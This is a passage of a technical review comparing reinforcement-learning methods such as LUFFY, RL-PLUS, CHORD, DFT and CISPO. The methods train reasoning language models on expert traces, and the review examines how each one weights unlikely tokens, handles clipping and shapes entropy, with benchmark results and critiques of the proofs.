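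LUFFY averaged 50.1, against 45.5 for on-policy training with the same data and group size. The untrained model averaged 19.0. The largest gains over on-policy training were on OlympiadBench (10.4 points) and AIME 2025 (7.8), while LUFFY did slightly worse on Minerva (37.5 against 39.3). LUFFY also beat on-policy training by 8.0 points on a smaller Qwen mathematics model and by 5.5 on a general-purpose Qwen model, and it helped a Llama model too. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) later reran LUFFY on the main model for *MOER*, and it scored 48.4.

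In the abstract, Yan and colleagues report larger gains of over 6.4 points in mathematics and over 6.2 on tests from other fields, but they measure these against the best earlier models from other groups, which had different training data. The gain over their own on-policy run is 4.6 points in mathematics and only 0.5 (57.8 against 57.3) on the other tests, which cover science and general knowledge. A longer LUFFY run of 860 steps reached 61.8 on those tests, but Yan and colleagues report no on-policy run of that length.

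The evidence for amplification itself comes from runs that add one change at a time:

| Training method | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| On-policy | 45.5 |
| On-policy with shaping | 42.0 |
| Plain mixing (expert trace, ratio p) | 44.4 |
| Mixing with shaping | 47.8 |
| Complete LUFFY | 50.1 |

Plain mixing scored 1.1 points below on-policy training, even though it used correct solutions from a much stronger model. Adding shaping raised the score by 3.4 points. This is the best single piece of evidence for amplifying unlikely expert tokens, because the two runs used the same expert traces and differed only in the weight. The rest of LUFFY's gain came from removing the clip on the model's own rollouts.

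The comparison has two limitations. Yan and colleagues used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results, to show that LUFFY's lead is statistically significant. That test covers chance variation in scores but not variation between training runs, and a repeat of the same training could easily differ by a point. The shaping function also changes the weights of likely and unlikely tokens together. A run that only lowered the weight of likely tokens, or only raised the weight of unlikely ones, would show which change matters.

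The low score for on-policy training with shaping may not show that amplifying unlikely tokens helps only when an expert supplies them, which is how Yan and colleagues interpret it. The ratio for a rollout divides by the old policy's probability, so it starts at 1 for every token, likely or unlikely. If the shaping function acts on that ratio, it multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, f′(1) = 0.083. This doesn't favour unlikely tokens, and it weakens the whole reward signal relative to the entropy bonus, which the experiments also used. A fair test would have to apply the shaping to the probability itself.

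A separate run suggests that more amplification is not always better. The average fell to 40.1 when on-policy training on seven rollouts was combined with an ordinary SFT loss on the expert trace, which reinforces unlikely tokens at nearly full strength. But an SFT loss also lacks the advantage, so it keeps reinforcing the trace at full strength after the policy has learned to solve the problem.

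### Entropy and the choice of constant

Yan and colleagues introduced shaping after tracking the policy's entropy during training. With plain mixing, entropy fell much faster than in on-policy training. Scores rose quickly at first, then levelled off and ended close to those of the on-policy run. This fits their explanation that the policy quickly concentrates its probability on expert tokens that were already likely, and then explores little.

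On-policy training also lost nearly all its entropy after about 200 steps. LUFFY's entropy stayed higher throughout and sometimes rose, for example between steps 200 and 250, while its scores kept improving. Yan and colleagues take the rises as a sign that the policy was exploring unlikely but crucial tokens. But LUFFY also removes clipping on rollouts, so the curves do not isolate the effect of shaping. An erratic policy can also have high entropy. Zhong and colleagues put LUFFY's expert objective into their own method, kept the clip on rollouts, and still found high entropy. They agree with Yan and colleagues that shaping raises entropy, but they think it raises entropy too much, by putting excessive weights on unlikely tokens.

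When Yan and colleagues gave the on-policy model and LUFFY eight attempts at each problem, both solved more problems as the sampling temperature rose. The on-policy model could still find other solutions despite its low entropy during training, so entropy during training is an imperfect measure of what a model can find when its sampling is more random.

The constant γ in the shaping function sets the maximum gain, which is 1/γ. Setting γ to 0.01 would allow a hundredfold gain and move the peak to a probability of about 0.01, while 0.5 would allow only a twofold gain and put the peak at 0.25. Yan and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and found that 0.1 gave the best score and that scores dropped notably at lower and higher values. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which used LUFFY as a comparison method, tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 and also chose 0.1.

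If unlikely tokens contain both lessons and noise, one would expect the best value to lie in the middle. The best value may depend on the task. When Zhong and colleagues trained a model to write programs, they raised LUFFY's constant from 0.1 to 0.2 to keep training stable, which halves the maximum gain. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, kept 0.1 in its LUFFY comparison.

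### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The convergence theorem by Yan and colleagues concerns the ratio-weighted update before shaping. Let J be the average reward, J₀ its starting value and J* its best possible value. Let L limit how quickly the gradient can change, and σ how large any single example's gradient can be. If every weight lies between w_min and w_max, then after K updates with a suitable step size

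smallest expected ‖∇J‖² so far ≤ σ × √[ 2(J* − J₀) × L × w_max ÷ (K × w_min) ]

The right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, a standard rate for noisy gradient methods.

The bound also contains the square root of w_max/w_min, which is large exactly when the policy assigns some expert tokens very low probability. If weights range from 0.001 to 1, the ratio is 1,000, and reaching the same bound takes 1,000 times as many updates as with equal weights. LUFFY's main run made 1,000 updates, so with this ratio its final bound would be no tighter than the bound for equal weights after one update. As the smallest weight approaches zero, the bound grows without limit and no longer provides a useful guarantee.

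The problem is worse in the proof, which assigns one weight to each whole trace. For a long expert trace, that weight is practically zero. The theorem assumes that clipping keeps weights away from zero, but LUFFY does not clip expert traces.

The proof also has a gap. One step replaces the average of the weight times the gradient with the weight times the average gradient, which is valid if the weight is unrelated to the gradient it multiplies. In mixed-policy training, however, the least familiar traces get the smallest weights, and their gradients point in different directions from those of familiar traces. The weighted updates can therefore lead to a different result than the unweighted gradient would. LUFFY may still converge in practice, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it to learn what the policy finds unlikely.

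Yan and colleagues' informal argument about variance has a similar weakness. They approximate the shaping function by a straight line around a ratio of 1, where its slope is 0.083, and conclude that shaped weights vary much less than plain ones. But amplification is supposed to make differences between small probabilities count for more, which increases the variance among unlikely expert tokens. Their ratios are close to 0, where the slope is 10, so by the same approximation shaping multiplies their variance by 100.

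### RL-PLUS and the mixture denominator

Dong and colleagues share the aim of learning from unlikely tokens but change the denominator. Their method, RL-PLUS, borrows from multiple importance sampling, a technique for combining samples from several sources. Instead of dividing by the probability under the one source that produced a sample, it divides by the average of the probabilities under all the sources. For an expert token, RL-PLUS uses the teacher and the old policy as its two sources:

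r = 2 × p ÷ (p_teacher + p_old)

The average protects against very large ratios. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gave it 0.01. The ordinary ratio is 90, and a few such tokens could dominate an update. The mixture ratio is 1.8/0.91, or about 2. When the old policy is close to the current one, the mixture ratio cannot go far above 2, however small the teacher's probability is.

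The mixture changes the ratio much less for a token to which the policy gives a low probability. If the policy gives the token a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gave it 0.9, the ordinary ratio is 0.0011 and the mixture ratio is 0.0022. The mixture can at most double the ordinary ratio. Learning these tokens quickly requires a large bias, whereas Dong and colleagues present the bounded bias of their estimator as an advantage.

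The teacher's probabilities are unknown in practice, so in RL-PLUS, Dong and colleagues estimate them by averaging two candidates, the old policy and a uniform policy that gives every token the same probability. This average minimises the expected squared error if each candidate has a probability of one half. The mathematics is sound, but neither candidate resembles DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the traces.

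They also assume that the space of possible traces has a volume of 1, which sets the uniform policy to 1 everywhere. If the same value applies to each token, the estimated teacher probability is (p_old + 1)/2. At the start of an update, when p equals p_old, the ratio becomes

r = 4p ÷ (1 + 3p)

This is about 4p for unlikely tokens, so RL-PLUS gives them four times the weight that the plain ratio does, which is less than half of LUFFY's maximum gain. The result depends heavily on the assumption about volume. A true uniform policy over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would give each token a probability of 1/150,000. The ratio for a token at 0.001 would then be about 1.33 instead of 0.004, and the push would be stronger than SFT's before multiplying by the advantage.

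RL-PLUS then multiplies the advantage of each expert token by √(1 − p), as a bonus for tokens that are correct but hard to find. This factor is almost 1 for any unlikely token, 0.71 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.32 at 0.9. It never exceeds 1, so it reduces the weight of likely tokens rather than increasing the weight of unlikely ones. Dong and colleagues prove that the bonus preserves the full gradient as p goes to zero, but their proof omits the ratio, which shrinks in proportion to p. With both factors included and the uniform policy set to 1, the effective weight is 4p(1 − p)^1.5/(1 + 3p). It peaks at a probability of about 0.27 and, like LUFFY's, falls to zero as p does.

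### What the RL-PLUS experiments add

Dong and colleagues used the same base model and kind of training data as Yan and colleagues, and also replaced one of eight rollouts with an expert trace. RL-PLUS averaged 53.4 on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1 for LUFFY and 45.5 for on-policy training. The LUFFY and on-policy scores match those Yan and colleagues published on every benchmark, so the comparison is probably between separate experiments. On six tests outside mathematics, including programming, RL-PLUS averaged 48.8 and on-policy training averaged 44.9.

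Their ablations are more informative than the headline, because they compare several denominators. The middle column gives the ratio of an unlikely token at the start of an update, with the uniform policy set to 1:

| Weight on expert tokens | Ratio when p is small | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy as denominator | 1 | 41.7 |
| Denominator of 1 | p | 44.6 |
| Estimated teacher as denominator | about 2p | 47.5 |
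| Mixture, without the bonus | about 4p | 50.9 |
| Mixture, with the bonus | about 4p | 53.4 |

The score for a denominator of 1 is close to the 44.4 that Yan and colleagues got for plain mixing. Doubling the ratio for unlikely tokens added about three points, and doubling it again added about three more. Using the old policy as the denominator gives these tokens full weight, and that run had the lowest score. Dong and colleagues also report that adding external data directly to the group made entropy explode and left the policy's output chaotic. Together with LUFFY's results, these runs suggest that moderate amplification works better than either the plain ratio or full weight.

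The pattern is suggestive, but the denominators also affect other tokens. At a probability of 0.5, the ratio rises from 0.5 with a denominator of 1 to 0.8 with the mixture, so the expert trace as a whole gains influence relative to the rollouts. The bonus added 2.5 points while barely changing the push on unlikely tokens, which supports the idea that part of the benefit comes from familiar text taking up less of the update. Dong and colleagues varied the bonus's strength through the exponent on (1 − p) and found small differences, with the best result at 0.5.

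One row in their ablation supports less than they claim. They report that removing multiple importance sampling lowers the average from 53.4 to 45.5, but the scores in that row are identical to those of plain on-policy training on all six benchmarks, so the run apparently used no expert traces. The row therefore shows that the traces helped, but not how much the mixture contributed. The fairer comparison is between the mixture without the bonus and the estimated teacher alone, which differ by 3.4 points.

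### What later methods kept

Methods from 2026 have mostly kept the mixed group and the advantage that fades as the policy improves, but replaced the weight. Zhong and colleagues divide p by its current value or 0.1, whichever is larger, and hold that denominator fixed during the update. A token with probability above 0.1 then gets the same push as in SFT, 1 − p, and a rarer token gets 10p(1 − p). They also multiply the whole expert part by 0.2, so a token with probability 0.001 gets a weight of 0.002, a fifth of what LUFFY gives it.

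When Zhong and colleagues used LUFFY's shaping in their method instead, the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 48.2, and the average on general tests fell from 59.0 to 58.0. These small differences do not favour stronger amplification. They regard all these objectives as softened forms of SFT, which is fair for likely tokens. But the methods differ greatly when a token's probability is near zero, because SFT's push on the logit stays close to 1 while theirs and LUFFY's approach 0.

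*RePO* (2026) objects that LUFFY has to fit the teacher's text into the policy's vocabulary, even where the two models split text differently. *RePO* attributes LUFFY's instability on hard problems to the resulting inconsistencies. If the objection is right, some tokens are unlikely because of how the conversion splits the text, and a larger weight amplifies them along with the useful ones.

Hou and colleagues amplify unlikely tokens more than LUFFY does. They keep the correct answer in the group and keep its advantage, but drop the ratio and the clip for that answer. The gradient is then the SFT gradient times the advantage, so the push on a token is A × (1 − p), which does not shrink as p goes to zero. The push still fades once the policy's own answers succeed. They first train the model on the facts with ordinary SFT, so few of the tokens should still be as unlikely as they were at the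 start.

They amplify these tokens more strongly because, in their view, a model learning to reason usually has the underlying ability already and only needs to be steered toward it, whereas steering can't produce a name or date the model has never seen. LUFFY's tenfold ceiling may therefore be high enough for mathematics, where the policy already gives most useful steps some probability, but far too low for a fact the policy has never seen.

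## The case for holding unlikely expert tokens back

The policy may assign a token a low probability because DeepSeek-R1 wrote a step that the policy would never have generated, or because DeepSeek-R1 opened with "Okay, let me figure out" where the policy would have put "To determine". The probability alone does not distinguish these cases. Learning the opening phrase has no benefit and does some harm, because each update changes parameters that the policy also uses for what it already does well.

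Zhang, Xie and colleagues base their method, CHORD, on this argument. They argue that expert traces can bring new abilities, but that tokens very unlike what the policy would write also disrupt patterns that already work, so the policy gets worse before it learns. Training should therefore give expert tokens the most weight where the policy is uncertain, and very little where it assigns them extremely low probability.

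### Damage first, learning later

Zhang, Xie and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, using traces from DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell over the first few epochs (passes through the data), rose above its starting level, then slipped a little. They call this pattern "shift-readapt-overfit". They attribute the initial dip partly to the fact that SFT only trains the policy to continue the expert's text, while at test time it has to continue its own.

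Scores can drop sharply at first. After one epoch on 500 expert examples, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on BFCL, a test of calling software tools correctly, fell from 46.2 to 34.0. Longer training raised it to 69.8. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did not recover. SFT lowered its score on AMC problems from 33.1 to 22.5, while RL alone raised it to 39.1.

SFT trains on every token of a trace, so these runs do not isolate the effect of the unlikely ones. The same group got more specific evidence by replacing DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model whose terser style is closer to that of the Llama policy. SFT followed by RL then scored 77.7 on BFCL, up from 76.1 with the stronger teacher. If only the quality of the solutions mattered, the score should have fallen. The difference is small and comes from one policy on one task, but it suggests that a teacher's style can itself hurt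 training.

The argument applies mainly to models with established behavior that expert data could disrupt. Zhang, Xie and colleagues mixed a constant share of expert data into the training of a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and the model's reward rose steadily with no sign of disruption. LUFFY's main experiments also started from a base model, so some of the disagreement between the two sides may come from starting with different kinds of model.

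### CHORD's two controls

LUFFY puts the expert trace into the group of rollouts. CHORD keeps it out and adds an SFT loss on a separate batch of expert traces:

L = (1 − μ) × L(GRPO) + μ × L(SFT)

Here μ is a coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets the expert's overall influence. Under this arrangement, an expert trace does not replace a rollout or raise the group mean, and the expert problems can differ from the RL problems. But the expert trace also has no advantage estimate, so its influence does not automatically fade when the policy starts to succeed.

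CHORD-μ, one version of the method, gradually reduces μ, the weight on the SFT loss. In the math experiments, μ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and stays there. SFT followed by RL is the same formula with μ switched from 1 to 0. Constant values of μ did worse than the gradual decay. Large values hurt performance, and even 0.02 brought no significant improvement over RL alone. Even with the decay, the reward still dipped at the start and the policy fully adopted the expert's verbose style.

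The second control acts on single tokens. As described earlier, unweighted expert data made the policy's entropy jump, while the ratio weight made it collapse. To avoid both, Zhang, Xie and colleagues multiply the SFT loss on each token by

φ(p) = p(1 − p)

where p is the policy's current probability of the expert's token. This weight is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. The version that uses it, CHORD-φ, keeps μ fixed at 0.1.

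The effective weight follows in one step. SFT pushes a token's logit up with strength 1 − p, so if the trainer treats φ as a constant during the update, the push becomes

p(1 − p) × (1 − p) = p(1 − p)²

This peaks at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/27, or about 0.148. φ must be treated as a constant, because if the gradient also passed through it, training would maximise p(1 − p) log p. That objective is −0.007 at p = 0.001 and −0.046 at p = 0.01, so the policy could improve its score by making very unlikely expert tokens even less likely.

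| Probability of the expert's token | Plain ratio | CHORD-φ | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0098 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.225 |
| 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 0.118 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The table leaves out μ and the advantage. When p is near zero, CHORD's weight is as small as the plain ratio's, so the policy learns very unlikely tokens just as slowly. CHORD multiplies the plain ratio's push on every token by 1 − p, which weakens the push on likely tokens and never strengthens it on any token.

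When the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9, CHORD and LUFFY assign it the same weight, one tenth of what the plain ratio would give. Although the two methods are based on opposite diagnoses of the problem, both do little to reinforce what the policy already writes. They differ on unlikely tokens, where LUFFY's weight is up to ten times as large as CHORD's.

### What CHORD achieved

For mathematics, Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 5,000 expert traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20,000 separate problems for RL. They tested it on three competition sets and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to engineering:

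| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 |
| RL only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 |
| Best SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 44.0 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 |

LUFFY trained here on 20,000 problems, compared with 45,000 in its own paper. The smaller training set seems to have made little difference, because the scores that Zhang, Xie and colleagues quote from the original paper (50.9 on AMC, 17.7 and 14.8 on the two AIME sets) are close to those in the table. LUFFY also needs an expert trace for every problem, so it presumably trained on four times as many traces as CHORD.

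On mathematics, the token weight adds little to what the decaying coefficient achieves alone. CHORD-φ scored 1.7 points higher than CHORD-μ on AMC and slightly lower on AIME 2025. The difference is much larger on MMLU-Pro, where CHORD-φ scored 56.2 and CHORD-μ scored 43.3, below RL without any expert. This result best fits the idea of protecting the model's existing habits, since the training did not cover most of the subjects in that test.

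Two other figures in the same column complicate it. Full-strength SFT followed by RL reached 51.3, so any damage from the unlikely tokens did not last. RL on mathematics alone raised the score from 24.7 to 45.8. Solving algebra problems does not teach history or psychology, so much of that rise probably comes from learning to reason before answering and to give the answer in the required format. This could also explain part of CHORD-φ's lead.

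The comparison with LUFFY does not isolate the effect of the token weight φ, because the two methods also differ in where the expert trace goes and how its influence fades. CHORD's own runs come closer. With μ fixed, the results were poor without the token weight and the best in the study with it. The way φ distributes weight across tokens seems to matter, not only how much it shrinks the expert's total influence. Since φ never exceeds 0.25, a μ of 0.1 amounts to at most 0.025, but a run with an unweighted μ of 0.02 had about that much influence and hardly improved on RL alone. A weight of the opposite shape, favouring unlikely tokens, did far worse.

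Under CHORD-φ, entropy neither collapsed early nor spiked, as the design intended. The gains were smaller on the tool-calling test, where CHORD-φ scored 78.5, RL alone 77.1 and LUFFY 76.1. CHORD used 500 expert traces for this test and LUFFY used 5,000. Zhang, Xie and colleagues attribute LUFFY's result to the heavier weight it gives improbable tokens. They think this weighting can still shift the policy too far when the expert and the policy differ greatly.

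### The same weight in supervised learning

The idea of giving more weight to demonstration tokens that the model already finds more probable predates reasoning models. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, applied it to summarising, translating and writing questions about a passage. Their method, GOLD, treats human-written references as traces from an unknown behaviour policy. They assume that this policy gives every reference the same probability, so the denominator of the importance ratio is a constant and they can drop it. Each token's weight is then the model's own probability of that token, multiplied by a reward.

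Pang and He soften this in two ways. They start from a model already trained on the references by maximum likelihood, the same objective as SFT, so few tokens are still extremely unlikely. They also tried minimum weights of up to 0.2. With a minimum of 0.1, a token with probability 0.001 gets a push of about 0.1 before the reward is applied, a hundred times what the plain ratio gives it. GOLD can therefore hold very unlikely tokens back much less than CHORD does.

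In question generation, GOLD raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the human reference, from 14.2 to 16.1. Human judges comparing stronger versions of the two models preferred GOLD's question in 38.0% of cases and the other model's in 28.5%. Yet GOLD's perplexity on unseen references rose from 29 to 158, which means that it assigned the human text as a whole a much lower probability. It gave most tokens very high probability and the rest very low probability. Pang and He accept lower recall in exchange for higher precision. They argue that one good output is enough for most of these tasks, and that the difficult examples the model fails to learn are sometimes noise.

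Much of the gain came from the reward. The simplest version of GOLD treats all references as equally good, so its main change is the probability weight. It scored only 15.0 in question generation and made almost no difference in summarising news. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) found that GOLD had the highest repetition and the lowest diversity in its tests. It also reports that the method captures only high-likelihood patterns and does badly when one input has many good outputs. Mathematics problems often have many good solutions too.

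Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive the same weight differently in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They rewrite the SFT gradient as an average over the policy's own samples, with a reward of 1 for samples that match the expert's answer and 0 for all others. For this average to equal the SFT gradient, the reward must be multiplied by 1/p, where p is the policy's probability of the expert's answer. On this reading, SFT is RL with a reward that grows without limit as the expert's answer becomes less likely. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels the 1/p factor by multiplying the loss on each token by the policy's probability of that token, which is treated as a constant when computing the gradient.

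The algebra is right, but the word "unstable" can mislead. The factor 1/p multiplies the derivative of p, which shrinks in proportion to p, so SFT's push on a logit is 1 − p and cannot exceed 1. SFT does push much harder on unlikely tokens than on likely ones, and DFT reverses this. DFT's push is p(1 − p), the same as that of a successful expert trace under the plain ratio when the denominator and the advantage are both 1.

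Models trained with DFT scored much higher than those trained with SFT. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3 before training, 23.6 after SFT and 37.2 after DFT. With a smaller model and the DeepSeek-R1 traces that Yan and colleagues had filtered for LUFFY, SFT reached 29.2 and DFT 38.2. Wu and colleagues also found that the tokens a DFT-trained model still considered least likely were generally connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. This supports the view that unlikely tokens are mostly a matter of style. But such words are the most common in any text, so they might also be the most frequent among likely tokens, and Wu and colleagues give no counts.

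### Opposite verdicts on one weight

Yan and colleagues argue that the weight p(1 − p) makes the policy ignore new skills, while Wu and colleagues argue that it improves generalisation. Both can be right, because they compare the weight with different alternatives.

SFT gives the most weight to tokens that the policy considers unlikely. DFT shifts that weight toward tokens with moderate probability and makes the policy more confident in them. This improves a model that has had no RL, and it resembles what RL would do. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, DFT on written solutions averaged 31.6, while GRPO, which used no expert traces, averaged 32.0.

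In mixed-policy training, the model's own rollouts already reinforce the steps it half knows. The trainer adds the expert trace to supply what the rollouts lack, but a weight that favours half-known steps makes the trace reinforce the same steps as the rollouts. This is consistent with the fast loss of entropy under plain mixing.

Wu and colleagues tested DFT on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions from real users. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They explain that DFT reinforces the model's existing predictions, and they warn that it may also work poorly on hard or unfamiliar problems, which are the ones that call for an expert.

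The other experiment adds RL after the supervised stage. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, compared many ways of weighting the SFT loss on logic puzzles. Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base only on tokens above a probability threshold gave the best score before RL. After identical RL, that model scored lowest, below even the one that started from ordinary SFT. The result comes from one model on synthetic puzzles, but it is direct evidence that favouring likely tokens can raise the score before RL yet lead to a worse model after RL.

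Zhang, Xu and colleagues still want to hold some expert tokens back, but by a different test. Their method, PEAR, weights a token by how likely the policy would be to continue as the expert did afterwards, rather than by how likely the token itself is. In the token-level form, the weight is the product of the importance ratios of all later tokens, discounted and limited to keep it stable. A surprising step therefore keeps a high weight if the policy could follow up on it, while a familiar step gets a low weight if it leads into text the policy is unlikely to write. Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 38.3% of the puzzles after PEAR and then RL, compared with 13.1% after ordinary SFT and then RL, the largest such gain they report.

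This partly answers the amplifiers' complaint, because it no longer penalises a new idea for being new. But, oddly, one very unlikely token late in a trace lowers the weight of everything before it and leaves its own weight unchanged. Some researchers also reject holding unlikely tokens back at all. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, gives more weight to the tokens whose expert probability the policy underestimates most, on the grounds that they contain the stronger corrective signal.

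### The expert as a yardstick

Huang, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* against any objective that rewards the policy for making expert traces more likely, whatever the weight. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the expert's solution lowers that of all the others. They conclude that entropy must fall and the policy must drift toward a single way of answering.

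The conclusion holds only once the policy already produces the expert's solution often. Suppose the policy chooses between its own solution and the expert's, and gives the expert's a probability of 1%. The entropy of that choice is 0.08 bits. Raising the expert's share to 50% increases entropy to 1 bit, and entropy falls only if the share rises further. This matches the jump in entropy that Zhang, Xie and colleagues saw with unweighted expert data. The results from Huang and colleagues are mixed. Entropy collapsed early under RL-PLUS, but they describe it as staying excessively high in the run with SFT before GRPO.

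Their alternative, CalibRL, uses the expert trace as a baseline for comparison. For each rollout they compute

Δ = log π(rollout) − log π(expert trace)

which is positive when the policy prefers its own answer to the expert's. They then add a loss of

|A| × LeakyReLU(−s × Δ)

where A is the rollout's advantage, and s is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The LeakyReLU function leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant, here 0.5. A correct rollout that the policy finds less likely than the expert trace therefore gets a full push upward, and half a push once it has overtaken the expert. A wrong rollout gets a full push downward while the policy prefers it to the expert's solution, and half a push after that. The factor |A| makes these pushes larger for rare successes and rare failures.

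The formula also includes the expert trace's probability. If the trainer holds this probability fixed, the trace only sets a threshold, and the policy never learns any of the expert's tokens. Otherwise, the policy becomes more likely to produce the expert trace after each wrong rollout and less likely after each correct one.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, on 9,695 geometry problems with solutions by GPT-4o. On three geometry tests, CalibRL averaged 44.9, compared with 39.5 for GRPO, 38.6 for LUFFY and 34.7 for RL-PLUS. With another model, InternVL3-8B, LUFFY scored 11.6 points below GRPO on a wider set of tests, and RL-PLUS scored 6.1 below. These results suggest that LUFFY's gains on text-only mathematics may not carry over to other models. They do not show that amplifying unlikely tokens caused the lower scores, since RL-PLUS amplifies them less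 than LUFFY does and still did worse on the Qwen model.

The expert also accounted for less than half of CalibRL's 5.5-point gain over GRPO. When Huang and colleagues replaced the expert baseline with one from a reference policy, the geometry average was still 42.7. About three points of the gain therefore came from how the loss treats the policy's own rollouts, and about two from having an expert to compare them with.

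## The case for changing the clipping rule

If the trainer uses the old policy as the denominator, every ratio starts at 1, so even a token with probability 0.001 gets a nearly full-strength update at first. But clipping removes the token's gradient once its probability has risen by a fifth, to 0.0012, so several teams keep this ratio and change the clipping rule.

Most papers that argue for changing the clipping rule study how models learn from their own rollouts. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on MiniMax's 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes early experiments in which GRPO failed to bring out long reasoning. MiniMax ran ablations and traced the failure mainly to clipping. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often open a new line of reasoning, were rare under the base model. Their importance ratios jumped after the first update on each batch, so clipping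 excluded them from later updates on that batch.

Updates to other text also change a rare token's ratio, so clipping can remove the token's gradient before that token has contributed to any update. In *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the trainer split each batch of 8,192 rollouts into 16 updates of 512 rollouts. If the first update makes "Wait" more likely, clipping can remove the word's gradient in the rollouts used for later updates. The rule should therefore most affect habits that many successful solutions share, which are a main reason for using expert traces.

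### A higher upper limit

The mildest change is to raise the upper limit and leave the lower one alone. *DAPO* calls this Clip-Higher and replaces the single ε with two:

clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high), with ε_low = 0.2 and ε_high = 0.28

The argument for changing the rule is that the usual upper limit holds back unlikely tokens, while very likely tokens can never reach it. In the team's own run, the tokens that hit the limit had an average probability below 0.2, though this is partly because very likely tokens can't hit it.

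Clip-Higher raised the entropy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 36 to 38. The team added its changes one after another, so the two-point gain may depend on the earlier changes. The model generated all the text it was trained on.

For an expert token with a probability of 0.001, the new rule raises the limit from 0.0012 to 0.00128. If the token's probability rises to the limit every round, it reaches 0.5 in about 25 rounds instead of 34, which is still far more rounds than most training runs would give it. *MiniMax-M1* reports that the higher limit helped less in its setup, which made 16 updates per batch. But *DAPO* also made 16, so the number of updates alone cannot explain the difference. MiniMax's unusual architecture may be part of the reason, because the clipping problem was especially severe in it.

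### Keeping the gradient beyond the limit

MiniMax's own solution, CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), limits the weight on a token without ever removing its gradient:

gradient = min(r, c) × A × ∇ log π

Here c is a cap slightly above 1, and the trainer treats min(r, c) as a constant. With a cap of 1.2 and an advantage of 0.875, the push on the token that starts at probability 0.001 is 0.87 at first. It grows to 1.05 as the probability reaches 0.0012 and stays close to that while the token is still rare. PPO's push would drop to zero at that point. In effect, CISPO multiplies the SFT push on a rising token by the advantage and the cap.

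CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half the training steps when both were used to train the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. MiniMax still used CISPO a year later, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues that found CISPO had the best long-run performance among the past year's RL algorithms for language models. These results come from models trained on their own rollouts.

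When the denominator is 1, CISPO does not increase the push on an expert token. The ratio is 0.001, far below the cap, so the push is 0.0009, as under the plain ratio. The general formula for CISPO also allows a lower bound on the weight. With a bound of 0.8, every expert token with a ratio below 0.8 would get a weight of 0.8, which is close to SFT. MiniMax switched the lower bound off for M1 and set it to zero for M2. This setting affects few tokens in a model's own recent rollouts, where ratios mostly stay near 1, but it would determine whether the policy learns the unlikely tokens in expert traces.

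Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, keep PPO's minimum but let a constant gradient through where PPO has none. Their method, GPPO (Gradient-Preserving clipping Policy Optimization), weights each token as follows:

| Token | PPO | GPPO | CISPO without a lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, ratio above 1 + ε | 0 | 1 + ε | 1 + ε |
| Failure, ratio below 1 − ε | 0 | 1 − ε | r |
| Failure, ratio above 1 + ε | r | r | 1 + ε |
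| All others | r | r | r |

With the same cap and no lower bound, GPPO and CISPO treat every successful token identically and differ only on failures. Su and colleagues' gradient formula therefore does not support their claim that GPPO, unlike CISPO, restrains overly optimistic updates on successful tokens.

In tests on competition mathematics and programming, GPPO did better than both Clip-Higher and CISPO, and CISPO beat Clip-Higher on AIME 2024. The policy had already gone through SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1, but the RL batches contained only its own rollouts. The experiment therefore shows that GPPO works after SFT on another model's traces, but not whether it works when the RL batches contain such traces.

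*CE-GPPO* (2025) multiplies the two preserved gradients by separate coefficients, β₁ for successes above the band and β₂ for failures below it. Setting both to zero gives PPO. A larger β₁ slows the fall in entropy, and a larger β₂ speeds it up. With β₁ = 0.5, the expert token at 0.001 would keep a push of about 0.52 after passing its limit.

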